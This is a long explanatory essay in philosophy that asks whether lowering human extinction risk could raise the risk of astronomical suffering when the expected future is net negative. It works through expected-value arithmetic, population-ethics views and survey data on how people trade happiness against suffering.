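# Why reducing existential risk may increase suffering risk when the expected far future is net negative

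## Extinction risk, existential risk and suffering risk

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out. Much of the writing on the long-term future treats lowering that probability as one of the best things anyone can do, because a surviving humanity could last for billions of years and settle other planets. A smaller group of philosophers and researchers agrees that the future could be that large but doubts that it would be good. They argue that if the future holds more bad than good in expectation, then making it more likely to happen makes the world worse and raises the chance of suffering on a scale that Earth has never seen. Whether they are right depends partly on how one weighs suffering against happiness and partly on forecasts about who or what will hold power. Assessing their argument also requires distinguishing some terms that people in the debate have often used interchangeably.

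### The three terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), defining it as a risk where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) specified that this meant potential for desirable development, and sorted existential catastrophes into four classes. Humanity may die out before it reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the most advanced technology that is feasible. It may also survive but never reach maturity, reach it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach it with good prospects and then ruin them.

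Extinction is only the first of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk. Dystopias mostly belong to the third, flawed realization. His 2002 paper already gave the example of an intolerant world government that is stable enough to last and realizes only a small part of the good that was possible. In practice, people often forget the classes other than extinction. In September 2016, for example, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described its subject as "human extinction-level risks".

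Bostrom also uses "humanity" more broadly than usual, to mean any intelligent life that originates on Earth. In his 2013 paper, he classifies a world in which unconscious machines replace biological intelligence under flawed realization, although every human being in it may be dead. If they are, humanity is extinct in the ordinary sense, but the machines still affect the universe.

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor thought this vocabulary conflated two very different kinds of disaster, those that end the future and those that fill it with misery. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), they defined suffering risks, or s-risks, as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". In the current wording, which dates from 2019 at the latest, "significant" means relative to the amount of suffering expected in the future. In 2017,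 the usual standard was absolute. Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a talk by Max Daniel, defines them in terms of severe suffering on a cosmic scale that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far, and Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) uses nearly the same test.

A very large future can meet the absolute definition of an s-risk fairly easily. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, thinks the future could hold vastly more suffering than Earth has seen, especially if many more individuals live in it. It adds that people who talk about s-risks often mean only outcomes worse than extinction. The absolute definition is more useful here because it leaves open whether a given s-risk is worse than extinction, which no definition should settle in advance.

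S-risks also differ by cause. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes three kinds: incidental s-risks, which are by-products of some large project; agential s-risks, where powerful beings do harm on purpose; and natural s-risks, which happen without any agent's intervention. Before the term "s-risk" was coined, Bostrom had granted in a note to the 2013 paper that on some theories of value there are states much worse than death. He suggested that his scale of severity could be extended to "hellish severity", but did not develop the idea there.

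### Where the risks overlap

Four imagined futures show how far existential risk and s-risk coincide.

| Future | Existential catastrophe? | Astronomical suffering? |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out and the universe stays empty | Yes | No |
| A permanent dystopia | Yes | Only if enough beings suffer |
| A flourishing civilization with a small miserable minority | No, on most readings | Only if the minority is astronomically large |
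| 10²⁵ unhappy beings added to 10³⁵ happy ones | No, on most readings | Yes |

Whether a dystopia involves astronomical suffering depends on its scale. Bostrom's example of a future that nearly everyone would call a dismal failure is a small human population surviving in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers go unused. If that population lasts a few thousand years and then dies out, it adds little to the suffering that has already occurred on Earth. If the same misery spread over thousands of planets for millions of years, the outcome would be both an existential catastrophe and astronomical suffering.

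The last row, the flourishing civilization, is Althaus and Gloor's own example. It has one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, a ratio that would leave today's Earth with less than one unhappy person. But the unhappy beings number 10²⁵, a billion times the number of human lives that Bostrom estimates Earth could hold over its next billion years. Althaus and Gloor count the event as an s-risk but not as an existential risk, because the civilization has kept almost all of its potential, except in what they call the rather weak sense that the future would have been even better if those 10²⁵ beings had been happy too.

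In *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish instead treat s-risks as one kind of existential risk under Bostrom's original definition, because s-risks curtail the potential of intelligent life. Daniel does too, with a qualification. Suppose suffering fills a quarter of the universe and happiness fills the rest. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering can call this the full realization of humanity's potential, which makes it an s-risk but not an existential risk. Someone who thinks no future with that much suffering could fully realize humanity's potential will call every s-risk existential. Bostrom's definition doesn't settle the disagreement, because what counts as "desirable" is a value judgment, and he says himself that the concept is partly evaluative. It is simplest to follow Althaus and Gloor and keep the two categories separate,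 because one can then ask whether work against one risk raises the other without assuming the answer in the definitions.

### Why extinction is the part in dispute

"Reducing existential risk" covers at least two kinds of work, and the argument applies only to policies that merely keep humanity alive. These shift probability from extinction to the whole range of futures in which humanity survives, including the terrible ones. A policy that prevents a permanent dystopia across the galaxy lowers both existential risk and s-risk, so nobody who worries about suffering has a reason to object to it.

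Daniel notes that some work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) bears on both extinction and s-risks. Disaster shelters, or measures against a pandemic that could kill everyone, may lower the probability of extinction, but to a first approximation they do not change how the future goes if humanity survives. In his toy example, guaranteeing that a superintelligent AI shuts down after a thousand years would do little to prevent extinction but would stop the AI from causing any long-lasting s-risk. Real measures rarely affect only extinction risk or only the quality of the future. Althaus and Gloor argue that global stability probably improves both the odds of survival and the quality of what follows, and that shelters might even worsen the future on average if the survivors rebuild with worse values and fiercer arms races.

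Classifying extinction as an existential catastrophe is not, by itself, evidence that it is worse than what would have happened otherwise. In 2002, Bostrom wrote that the definition of sudden extinction disasters implicitly assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing, and that if not existing really were better, a collective decision to stop reproducing should not count as a disaster. By 2013, he counted all premature extinction as existential catastrophe, even where some theories of value would call it relatively benign. But he denied that existential catastrophes are bad by definition, writing that one might be beneficial if it pre-empted another that would have been worse.

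### Expected value and the size of the future

The comparison uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a future has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −200, its expected value is 9 − 20, or −11, so it is net negative in expectation even though it will probably be good. The reverse is also possible. Althaus and Gloor think that most expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures with vast amounts of it, so the average over all futures may be positive while the median future is much less likely to be.

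The sum is made up of the experiences of sentient beings. Sentience is the capacity for subjective experience, in particular the capacity to suffer. Humans are sentient, many animals very probably are, and digital minds (minds that run on computing hardware) may be, if such minds are possible. A civilization of machines that feel nothing would add neither happiness nor suffering, however large or rich it became.

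The case for the overwhelming importance of the far future rests on multiplying the value of a life by the number of lives the future could hold. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between the first two is greater, but Parfit thought the difference between the last two was, because the third outcome also prevents the rest of history, and Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. Bostrom calculates that a billion people at a time, for a billion years, make about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives in expectation. He assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that value adds up across lives, and that it does not matter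 when a life takes place. Critics dispute the first assumption. If the lives, or those of the other sentient beings that come with them, are bad on balance, the same multiplication gives an equally enormous loss.

The figures are far larger if humanity settles space. Bostrom's lower bound for biological humans in the reachable universe is 10³⁴ years of life, or about 10³² lives of a century each, assuming one planet per thousand stars could support a billion people for a billion years. Even if the chance that humanity ever settles other planets were only one in a billion, settlement would still add 10²³ expected lives, ten million times as many as Earth alone could hold. If most future minds are digital, his lower bound rises to 10⁵⁴ years of subjective life.

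In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge that space colonization is not too unlikely if humanity survives, and conclude that nearly all expected future beings live in futures where it happens. Their conclusion does not depend on a one-in-a-billion chance, which one could reasonably distrust. They therefore treat the value of a future with humanity as practically the same as the value of space colonization by humans or their successors, and most later contributions to the debate do too. Conditions on Earth over the next few centuries barely affect the total value, except through their effects on the values and institutions that eventually spread.

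### How the debate developed

The early literature assumed that the future would be net positive. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that advanced technology could sustain a very large population living happy lives, so every year of delay in colonizing the universe means that some lives worth living are never lived. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should worry less about speed than about safety, meaning the probability that colonization eventually occurs.

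Brian Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, came to the opposite view of colonization. He wrote the essay in December 2011, revised it heavily up to October 2013 and last updated it in July 2019, so the current text doesn't reliably show what he originally thought. He puts the probability at about 70% that colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces. This figure leaves out happiness, so it is not an estimate of whether the future would be bad on balance. Tomasik wanted people who shared his concerns to bargain with supporters of colonization rather than fight it.

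Althaus and Gloor credit Tomasik with having "essentially coined" the term suffering risk, and they date his essay to 2013, when it last had major revisions. Their own essay followed in September 2016. They expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, plausibly by quite a large factor, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering are given equal weight. But they reject the ratio of a million to one that some prominent effective altruists had given them in private. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and most of this debate has taken place within it. Althaus and Gloor's case for giving priority to suffering risks rests on suffering-focused ethics, the neglect of the problem and doubts about such confident ratios.

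Brauner and Grosse-Holz, funded by the Centre for Effective Altruism, then argued the opposing case at length. They concluded that efforts to reduce extinction risk look positive in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences, ranging from roughly neutral on some to extremely positive on others. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that this conclusion is not robust, and disputed both their ethical premises and their forecasts.

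Two later works deserve different amounts of weight. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* is a criticism-contest entry by a team that began with little background in the subject and committed beforehand to the critical side, so it is more useful as a collection of objections than as evidence of where an open inquiry leads. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that we should replace expected value with a decision rule that gives more weight to worse outcomes. He argues that such rules sometimes favour hastening extinction, even for people who accept the usual theories of what makes a future good.

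## The argument and its arithmetic

The case against extinction-risk reduction needs five premises.

1. Of two policies, the better one is the one with the higher expected value.
2. Extinction-risk reduction raises the probability that humanity survives.
3. The surviving futures it adds are, on average, as good or bad as surviving futures in general.
4. It changes nothing else about the future.
5. In expectation, the future is worse if humanity survives than if humanity dies out.

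Reducing extinction risk therefore makes the world worse in expectation. Most of the dispute is about the last premise, but the third and fourth are easy to overlook, and the conclusion can fail if either is false.

### From the premises to the conclusion

Let p be the probability that humanity survives, Vs the expected value of the future if it does, and Ve the expected value if it does not. The expected value of the future as a whole is

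pVs + (1 − p)Ve.

Now suppose a policy raises p by a small amount d. The expected value becomes (p + d)Vs + (1 − p − d)Ve, and subtracting the old value from the new one leaves

d(Vs − Ve).

The original probability p has dropped out, so the result is the same whether humanity was nearly safe or nearly doomed to begin with. The size of d affects how much the policy matters, but whether it helps or harms depends only on whether Vs is greater than Ve. *Formalizing Extinction Risk Reduction vs. Longtermism*, a short forum post, states the same result as a theorem.

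Ve need not be zero, since animals, aliens or machines may outlast humanity, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if it is.

### More suffering, or less value

People who make this argument often conflate the claim that survival makes astronomical suffering more probable with the claim that survival lowers expected value.

If the probability of astronomical suffering is s when humanity survives and e when it dies out, then raising the probability of survival, p, by d raises the overall probability of such suffering by d(s − e). Claim A is therefore true whenever s is greater than e, regardless of how much happiness the future contains. Someone who expects a wonderful future can accept A and still favor reducing existential risk, just as an airline can still be worth starting even though it makes plane crashes more likely.

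Claim B requires Vs to be lower than Ve even after counting everything good about the surviving futures. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, if every surviving future held only a small, miserable remnant on a ruined Earth, B would be true but A would not, because survival would lower expected value without making astronomical suffering more likely.

Tomasik's estimate of a 70% chance that colonization would increase total suffering is evidence for A. He reached it by taking ways colonization might reduce suffering and looking for counterparts that would increase it. For instance, colonizers might relieve the suffering of animals on other planets, but they might also take animals to planets that have none. His most general reason is that life confined to planets captures only a tiny fraction of its stars' energy. A civilization that captured much more could run far more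 minds, so total suffering would probably rise unless suffering were exceedingly rare among them. He gives about a 30% chance that technological development prevents more suffering than it causes.

Tomasik's figure cannot establish B because it leaves out happiness, and the same energy could power happy minds. It also isn't an estimate of expected suffering, because a probability doesn't include the amounts of suffering added or removed. If colonization had a 70% chance of adding one unit of suffering and a 30% chance of removing three, it would reduce expected suffering by 0.2 units. The energy argument suggests that colonizers could instead add far more suffering than they could remove, since they can remove only the suffering that would otherwise exist.

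### A worked example

Suppose that extinction is worth 0, and that humanity currently has an 80% chance of surviving. If it survives, there is a 90% chance of a good future worth +100, a 9% chance of a poor one worth −10, and a 1% chance of a terrible one worth −20,000. Then

Vs = 0.90 × 100 − 0.09 × 10 − 0.01 × 20,000 = 90 − 0.9 − 200 = −110.9.

The table compares this with a case in which the terrible future is worth −5,000 and everything else stays the same.

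| | Terrible future worth −20,000 | Terrible future worth −5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Vs | −110.9 | +39.1 |
| Expected value at p = 0.80 | −88.7 | +31.3 |
| Expected value at p = 0.81 | −89.8 | +31.7 |
| Effect of the extra 1% of survival | −1.1 | +0.39 |
| Chance of the terrible future | rises from 0.80% to 0.81% | rises from 0.80% to 0.81% |

The last row shows claim A, which is the same in both cases. Claim B holds only in the case where the terrible future is worth −20,000. Vs changes sign when the terrible future is worth −8,910.

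In both cases, humanity has a 90% chance of a good future if it survives, but survival has negative expected value in the first. Showing that most possible futures are good therefore doesn't refute a pessimist about the future. The pessimist also has to show more than that a terrible future is possible, because the −5,000 case includes one and survival still has positive expected value there.

The result is also sensitive to small probabilities. With the terrible future still valued at −20,000 and the good and poor futures still in a ratio of ten to one, survival has positive value if the terrible future has less than about a 0.45% chance. Two people who disagree only about whether that chance is one in a hundred or one in three hundred would therefore disagree about whether humanity's survival is good. People who agree on every probability could still disagree about survival if they weigh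 suffering differently, because the values in the table already include that judgment.

### The futures that a rescue adds

The example spreads the extra 1% of survival over good, poor and terrible futures in the proportions that surviving futures have in general. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, challenged that step as optimists use it when they multiply a small reduction in risk by the astronomical value of the whole future. He argued that preventing extinction soon mostly raises the probability of worlds only slightly better than those in which humanity dies out soon. The last human might die in 2050 instead of 2049, for example. In one illustration he imagined 101 possible futures, starting at a value of 0 and rising roughly tenfold at each step to about 10¹⁰⁰. If a policy only moves probability from the lowest future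 to the next one up, it gains at most 9, however valuable the highest future is. His reasoning was partly empirical, since he knew of no intervention whose estimated effects on welfare last longer than a few centuries.

If Grilo is right, the pessimists' argument weakens as much as the optimists' does, because a short reprieve would bring neither astronomical happiness nor astronomical suffering. A and B would both shrink to almost nothing.

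Several commenters on the post disagreed with Grilo. One asked why the same reasoning wouldn't show that medical care during birth has a negligible effect on life expectancy. Birth takes up about 0.0001% of a life, but a baby who survives it can expect to live for decades. Another pointed out that the chance of reaching the distant future is the product of the chances of surviving each year until then. Raising the chance for one year raises the whole product in proportion, unless the chances for later years fall just enough to cancel the gain. Grilo accepted that his view implied such a cancellation. He explained that moving probability to a nearby world is much easier than moving it to a distant one, and that he did not expect humanity to get worse at managing risks.

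The commenters' argument is more convincing. The difficulty of averting a disaster is separate from what happens afterward. If a pandemic is prevented in 2030, humanity's prospects in 2031 are much the same as if the danger had never existed. Effects that last for many centuries are also hard to measure, so the lack of measured examples is weak evidence that there are none.

One commenter suggested that averting extinction might shift probability from futures worth about nothing to both better and worse ones. Anyone who believes this, the commenter added, needs to explain why averting extinction is good.

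A weaker version of Grilo's objection holds. The futures that a policy adds may differ from the average surviving future, so the correct formula is d(Vm − Ve), where Vm is the expected value of the futures added at the margin. If half of the rescued worlds soon perish from another cause, with little happening in between, the loss in the −20,000 case falls from 1.1 to about 0.55. A different mixture of futures can change the sign. In the same case, if the rescued worlds had only a 0.4% chance of turning terrible, rescuing them would be good even though the average surviving future is bad. In the −5,000 case, where the average is good, rescuing worlds with a 2% chance of turning terrible would do harm.

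Rozendal (2019), in the philosophy master's thesis *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, notes that survival could be a good sign, because it might mean that humanity had overcome egoism, tribalism, war and short-sightedness. Surviving futures would then look better than the future in general. But a world that survives only because someone stocked a shelter provides less of that evidence than one that survived by becoming wiser, so worlds rescued in this way may do somewhat worse than other survivors. The inference is weaker for natural dangers such as asteroids, because an asteroid's approach is not evidence about the character of the civilization in its path.

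### Duration, population and quality

How much is at stake in a rescue depends on the dangers that come afterwards. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, modelled this by splitting the value of the future into three factors and adding up their product over time:

V = Σ P(t)N(t)Q(t).

P(t) is the probability that humanity reaches period t, N(t) is the expected number of morally relevant beings alive then, and Q(t) is the average value of their lives during that period. Reducing extinction risk raises P(t).

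Suppose the risk of extinction is the same in every century. The expected future is then 99 centuries long if the risk is 1% per century, and one century long if it is 50%. Cutting this century's risk by some fraction lengthens the expected future by that fraction of a century, whatever the level of risk, so halving it adds half a century. When risk is lower, surviving this century secures a longer expected future, but there is also less risk to remove, and the two effects cancel. Sittler credits this result to the philosopher Toby Ord.

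Reducing risk now has a much larger effect if the risk later falls. In Sittler's example, risk is 10% per century for a thousand years and 0.1% per century after that. Halving this century's risk then adds about 19.5 centuries to humanity's expected future. Risk might fall that far if humanity survives the invention of every dangerous technology, or spreads over so many planets that no local disaster could end it.

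These results assume that the added centuries are good. Sittler observes that if most of the future is bad, raising P(t) or N(t) generally does more harm than good, so the 19.5 added centuries would be harmful. Reducing extinction risk can therefore do astronomical harm only if risk falls low enough for the future to be long, or the population grows enough to make up for a short one. These are also the conditions under which it could do astronomical good. A pessimist who expects humanity to stay on one planet and always face high risks therefore has no reason to expect astronomical harm from reducing extinction risk.

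Multiplying the average population by the average quality of life gives the correct expected value if the two are independent across possible worlds. Sittler assumes this but says it is doubtful, because the technology that permits a huge population could also make lives much better. In that case the product would be too low, but it could also be too high. Given an even chance of ten beings with lives worth +1 each or a thousand beings with lives worth −1 each, the average quality across the two worlds is zero, and so is the product. The true expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000, or −495, because the quality of life in the largest futures determines nearly all of it.

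Sittler thinks that those who control the future will probably have good lives, and that a negative average would have to come from beings who do not control their own lives. He adds that if nobody today can influence the quality of life in the far future, people would have to guess whether that future will be good or bad and lower or raise the probability of extinction accordingly. He calls this "a decision with astronomical stakes based on very little evidence".

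### Work that also changes the quality of the future

If a policy changes Vs and Ve as well as p, the total effect for small changes is roughly

(Vs − Ve) × change in p + p × change in Vs + (1 − p) × change in Ve.

*Formalizing Extinction Risk Reduction vs. Longtermism* leaves the later terms out of its theorem, an assumption its footnote describes as "obviously not true but for simplicity". The post then compares improving the surviving future with making survival more likely. Improving the future is the better choice when the gain in its value, multiplied by the probability of survival, exceeds the gain in that probability multiplied by the value of survival. When survival has negative value and extinction is worth 0, any effort that improves surviving futures is better than any effort that only makes them more likely.

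In the worked example, the later terms easily outweigh the first. If the terrible future is valued at −20,000, raising survival from 80% to 81% lowers expected value by 1.1. The policy would break even if it also reduced the terrible future's chance given survival from 1% to about 0.993%, with the difference going to the good future. The optimist's result is just as sensitive. If the terrible future is valued at −5,000, the policy raises expected value by 0.39, but an increase in that chance from 1% to a little under 1.01% would cancel the gain. Both shifts are smaller than a hundredth of a percentage point, and nobody can forecast a pandemic treaty's effects on the far future that precisely.

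Rozendal thinks that reducing extinction risk could be good even if the future is worse than extinction, mainly because of its side effects. The wars and diseases that could kill everyone could also kill a large part of humanity and leave the survivors with worse prospects, so preventing them may improve Vs as well as raise p. He concludes that this counts in favour of preventing them if global catastrophes seldom end in extinction. His conclusion depends on the survivors' prospects being worse, but the arithmetic shows that they would not have to be much worse.

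### When the same future is both good and bad

All these formulas require a single number for the value of each future. Rozendal shows how hard it can be to assign that number, even for someone who knows exactly what a future contains. He describes a future by how many lives have positive welfare, how many have negative welfare, and the average welfare in each group. He then asks how it ranks against extinction under different moral theories.

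He compares a symmetric view with one on which creating an unhappy life counts ten times as much as creating an equally happy one. On both views, his imagined utopia is good and his dystopia is bad. But the views differ on a future he calls "Decent & Big", which contains 10²⁴ units of happiness and half as much suffering. On the symmetric view it is worth +0.5 × 10²⁴. On the other view, which here counts happiness at a tenth of its symmetric value, it is worth 0.1 × 10²⁴ − 0.5 × 10²⁴, or −0.4 × 10²⁴. The two views give opposite signs to any future with more happiness than suffering but less than ten times as much, and the gap between their values grows in proportion to the population.

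Someone unsure which view is right could average them, weighting each by its probability. Rozendal thinks this is the right approach in principle but finds that the views have no agreed common scale. The asymmetric view could mean that happiness counts for a tenth of what the symmetric view supposes, or that suffering counts for ten times as much. Taken alone, these two readings rank every future identically, but they can give different results when averaged with the symmetric view. For someone who finds both views equally likely, Decent & Big is worth +0.05 × 10²⁴ if the asymmetric view shrinks happiness, and −1.75 × 10²⁴ if it magnifies suffering. Whether this future is net negative therefore has no answer until someone settles how to compare the two views.

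### Not knowing whether the future is good

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that we may have no idea whether the future will be good. Its evidence is the poor record of long-range forecasting. Philip Tetlock, for example, studied experts' political and economic predictions for twenty years and found that their accuracy declined toward chance five years out. The arguments for and against reducing extinction risk both depend on forecasts that reach millions of years ahead.

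On the strongest version of the preprint's view, every possible utopia has an equally plausible dystopia to match it. The probabilities are then symmetric around zero, so the expected value of the long-term future is zero. Extinction would still kill the eight billion people alive today. That would be a loss of about 4 × 10¹¹ years of life, far less than the 10¹⁶ years that one well-known estimate assigns to a biological extinction event. On nearly all of the preprint's estimates, work to prevent such an event would then be less cost-effective than the best global health charities.

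Such complete ignorance defeats claim B, at least if extinction is otherwise worth nothing, because the expected value of survival would not be negative. It does not defeat claim A, because half of the probability is on futures that are bad on balance, and many of these would be enormous. The preprint therefore concludes that the only existential risks that would remain astronomically important are those that are also s-risks. It quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two leading defenders of prioritizing the far future, who accept that preventing extinction would no longer be good if civilization's continued existence were bad in expectation. They reply that work on AI can still improve a civilization that will exist either way.

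A slight departure from complete ignorance changes the expected value drastically. The preprint considers 100 possible futures, ranging from one in which all lives are good to one in which all are bad. It spreads probability evenly within the good half and evenly within the bad half. If g is the total probability of the good half, the expected value is (g − 0.5) times the number of lives. With 10²⁴ lives to come, a g of 50.00000001% makes the future worth 10¹⁴ good lives, and a g of 49.99999999% makes it equally bad. No one's beliefs about the distant future are precise enough to distinguish between these two probabilities.

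The preprint's threshold for smaller futures appears to be a mistake. The preprint reports that when 10¹⁶ years of life are at stake, a g of 50.1% makes preventing biological extinction cheaper than the best charities, which save a year of life for $100, on four of its six cost estimates. But under its own model, a g of 50.1% leaves an expected value of only 10¹³ years, a thousandth of the total. Each year of life then costs a thousand times the original estimate, and none of the six estimates meets the $100 standard. The reported costs correspond to a g of about 81%, well above the 50% that would represent ignorance.

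Whether survival is good or bad depends on much smaller differences in g than whether an intervention beats the best charities. At a g of 49.9%, the expected loss from a surviving future is 10¹³ years of life, about 25 times what everyone alive today would lose by dying. The two losses are equal when g is 49.996%.

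## How much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering

The thresholds in *Axiological Cluelessness* assume that one bad life cancels one good one. If a bad life instead counts twice as much as a good one, complete ignorance about the future gives an expected loss equal to half the number of lives, instead of zero, and survival breaks even only if the good half of the 100 futures has a probability of about 83%. If a bad life counts three times as much, survival breaks even only if the good half is certain, because on average a quarter of the lives in that half are bad. The forecast is the same in each case, so whether a future is net negative depends on how much happiness is taken to make up for how much suffering.

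### The main rules

A useful test case is Althaus and Gloor's flourishing civilization, which has 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. We assume that the happiness and suffering are equally intense and that the alternative is an empty universe worth 0.

On the symmetric total view, the value of a future is its total happiness minus its total suffering. The civilization is then worth almost exactly 10³⁵ happy lives, and survival is good whenever expected happiness exceeds expected suffering.

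A weighted view replaces the simple subtraction with

value = H − wS,

where H is total happiness, S is total suffering and w is the weight on suffering. The symmetric view is the case where w is 1. The sign changes when w equals H/S, which for this civilization is ten billion, so almost nobody who merely puts extra weight on suffering would prefer the empty universe.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One way to model this is to pass each person's lifetime welfare u through a function that flattens as u rises, such as 1 − e^(−u/50), and add up the results. The weight on suffering then grows with its severity. A life at −1 counts about 2% more than a life at +1, while a life at −100 counts 7.4 times as much as a life at +100. Survival can still be good if the worst lives are rare enough. Because this version assesses whole lives, an hour of agony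 in a long and happy life hardly affects the total.

Some philosophers think that creating happy people has no value at all. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that "we are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Few extend this neutrality to miserable lives. The view that creating an unhappy life is bad but creating a happy one is neutral is called the asymmetry. On this view, the civilization's 10³⁵ happy lives add no value, and its 10²⁵ unhappy ones make it far worse than an empty universe. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) note in *Population ethical intuitions* that some philosophers have claimed the asymmetry favors human extinction, because some future people will almost certainly have lives dominated by suffering. Other philosophers dispute this inference.

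Person-affecting views can lead to this neutrality. On these views, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. If being created cannot make anyone better or worse off, the civilization is neither better nor worse than the empty universe, and extinction is bad only for the people alive when it happens. The far future then gives no reason to prevent extinction or to welcome it. Some defenders of these views hold that a bad life can make someone worse off than never existing, although a good life cannot make anyone better off, and this leads back to the asymmetry.

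Lexical views take their name from the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Someone with a lexical view compares futures by their extreme suffering and considers happiness only to break a tie. An empty universe contains no extreme suffering, so a future with a single victim is worse, however many happy people live in it. The same is true of improbable victims if one compares expected amounts, since a one-in-a-billion chance of a million victims is an expected 0.001 victims, which is more than zero. Any nonzero chance of extreme suffering therefore makes a future worse than an empty universe, however good the rest of that future is expected to be. Ignoring very small probabilities would change this result only if the chance that somebody suffers extremely were very small, which is unlikely in a future of 10³² lives.

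The argument is less simple if the universe would still contain sentient beings after humanity was gone, because a lexical view then requires an estimate of the extreme suffering both with and without humanity.

### A weight of ten

For views that give extra weight to suffering, the ratio of happiness to suffering matters a great deal. In an online discussion, Tomasik accepted as reasonable an estimate that expected future happiness is 2 to 50 times expected future suffering, if one trades pleasure against pain at the rates ordinary people use. At those rates, survival is good across the whole range. If suffering counts 10 times as much, the total for each unit of suffering ranges from −8 to +40, so it could be negative or positive. If suffering counts 100 times as much, the total is negative across the whole range.

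Tomasik calls the ordinary exchange rates between happiness and suffering "insane". He describes them as something like accepting a minute of medieval torture in return for a few days or weeks of good life. At his own rate, he thinks the future is almost guaranteed to be negative in expectation.

Defenders of the ordinary rates can cite everyday choices. People don't put down a pet with a painful but treatable injury, and they are glad to have children whose lives will certainly contain some pain. These examples support the view that happiness can outweigh some suffering, but they are weak evidence about torture, and in most of them the one who suffers also benefits. In most future cases, some beings will suffer and others will be happy.

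### What people say when asked

Caviola and colleagues tested how ordinary people weigh happiness against suffering in nine online experiments with 5,776 participants recruited in the United States. In three of them, they asked what percentage of a population would have to be happy for its existence to be better than its non-existence. Some participants instead judged the balance of happy and unhappy time within each life, and gave nearly the same answers.

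| Happiness and suffering compared | Sample | Average share that must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feeling like falling in love and a feeling like being tortured | 474, including those judging lives | 75.6% | 3.1 |
| Extreme happiness and extreme suffering, on a scale from −100 to +100 | 356 across the four versions using this scale | 72.0% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness and extreme suffering, same scale | | 82.0% | 4.5 |
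| Extreme happiness and mild suffering, same scale | | 61.9% | 1.6 |
| Mild happiness and mild suffering, same scale | | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| Mild happiness and mild suffering, stated to be equally intense | 278, including those judging lives | 61.8% | 1.6 |

The ratio of three to one does not establish a weight of 3. Participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love, in which case even someone with a symmetric view would demand more happy people than unhappy ones. The researchers stated only in the last experiment that the two experiences were equally intense, and that a typical person would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. The average ratio then fell to about 1.6, and the most common answer was 51% happy, the lowest whole number above half. About 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%. The average therefore combines many people who hold something close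 to the symmetric view with others who put extra weight on suffering.

Participants no longer gave suffering extra weight when they judged adding one person to a world. In one experiment, 157 participants rated adding an extremely happy person to a million neutral people about as good as adding an extremely unhappy person was bad. A second experiment with 369 participants gave the same result for an empty world and for a world of ten billion. Most people therefore seem to reject the asymmetry.

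An imbalance reappeared when Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to compare civilizations that last for millions of years and differ only in size. On average, participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. When everyone was unhappy, they preferred the smaller population, and this preference grew stronger as the numbers rose. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* uses this pattern to argue that most people would care more about preventing a vast miserable population than about creating a vast happy one.

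*The consequences of pessimism* (Bergström, 1978) expressed a view with the same structure long before the experiment: the number of people is rather insignificant if all of them are happy, but more unhappy people always make things worse. On views like this, the size of a future can determine whether it is good or bad overall. Suppose the value of happy lives grows with the square root of their number, the badness of unhappy lives grows in direct proportion to theirs, and one person in 10,000 is unhappy. A population of a million is then worth about +900, a population of 100 million about 0, and a population of ten billion about −900,000. Under these assumptions, space colonization would turn a good civilization into a terrible one without making anybody's life worse.

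The experiment weakly supports such a view. The instructions ruled out overcrowding and scarce resources, but several participants worried about crowding anyway. Participants' median answer for the ideal size of the unhappy civilization was 100, but anyone who simply wanted less misery would have said zero.

People give much higher ratios when asked how they would act. In a pilot study, Caviola and colleagues asked 172 people how many happy people a new world with 10 suffering people would need before they would push a button to create it. The median answer was 1,000, or a hundred to one. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may judge it wrong to create a world they would still call good, though they warn that the wording may explain part of the gap. The Center for Reducing Suffering also cites a small survey by Tomasik in which about 45% of 99 respondents said that no number of extra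 happy years would make them accept one minute of extreme suffering.

Depending on the question, survey respondents put the exchange rate near 1.6, near 100, or say that no amount of happiness is enough. Tomasik's range of 2 to 50 falls between the first two figures, so surveys cannot show whether the future would be net positive or net negative by an ordinary person's values. People also would not always defend their answers. In one experiment with 482 participants, people tended to prefer a world with 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to a world with only the first thousand, apparently because the larger world had a better average. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Reinstein summarizes two commissioned evaluations, calls the research a strong start that needs follow-up, and reports that one evaluator had concerns that might make any such exercise less meaningful.

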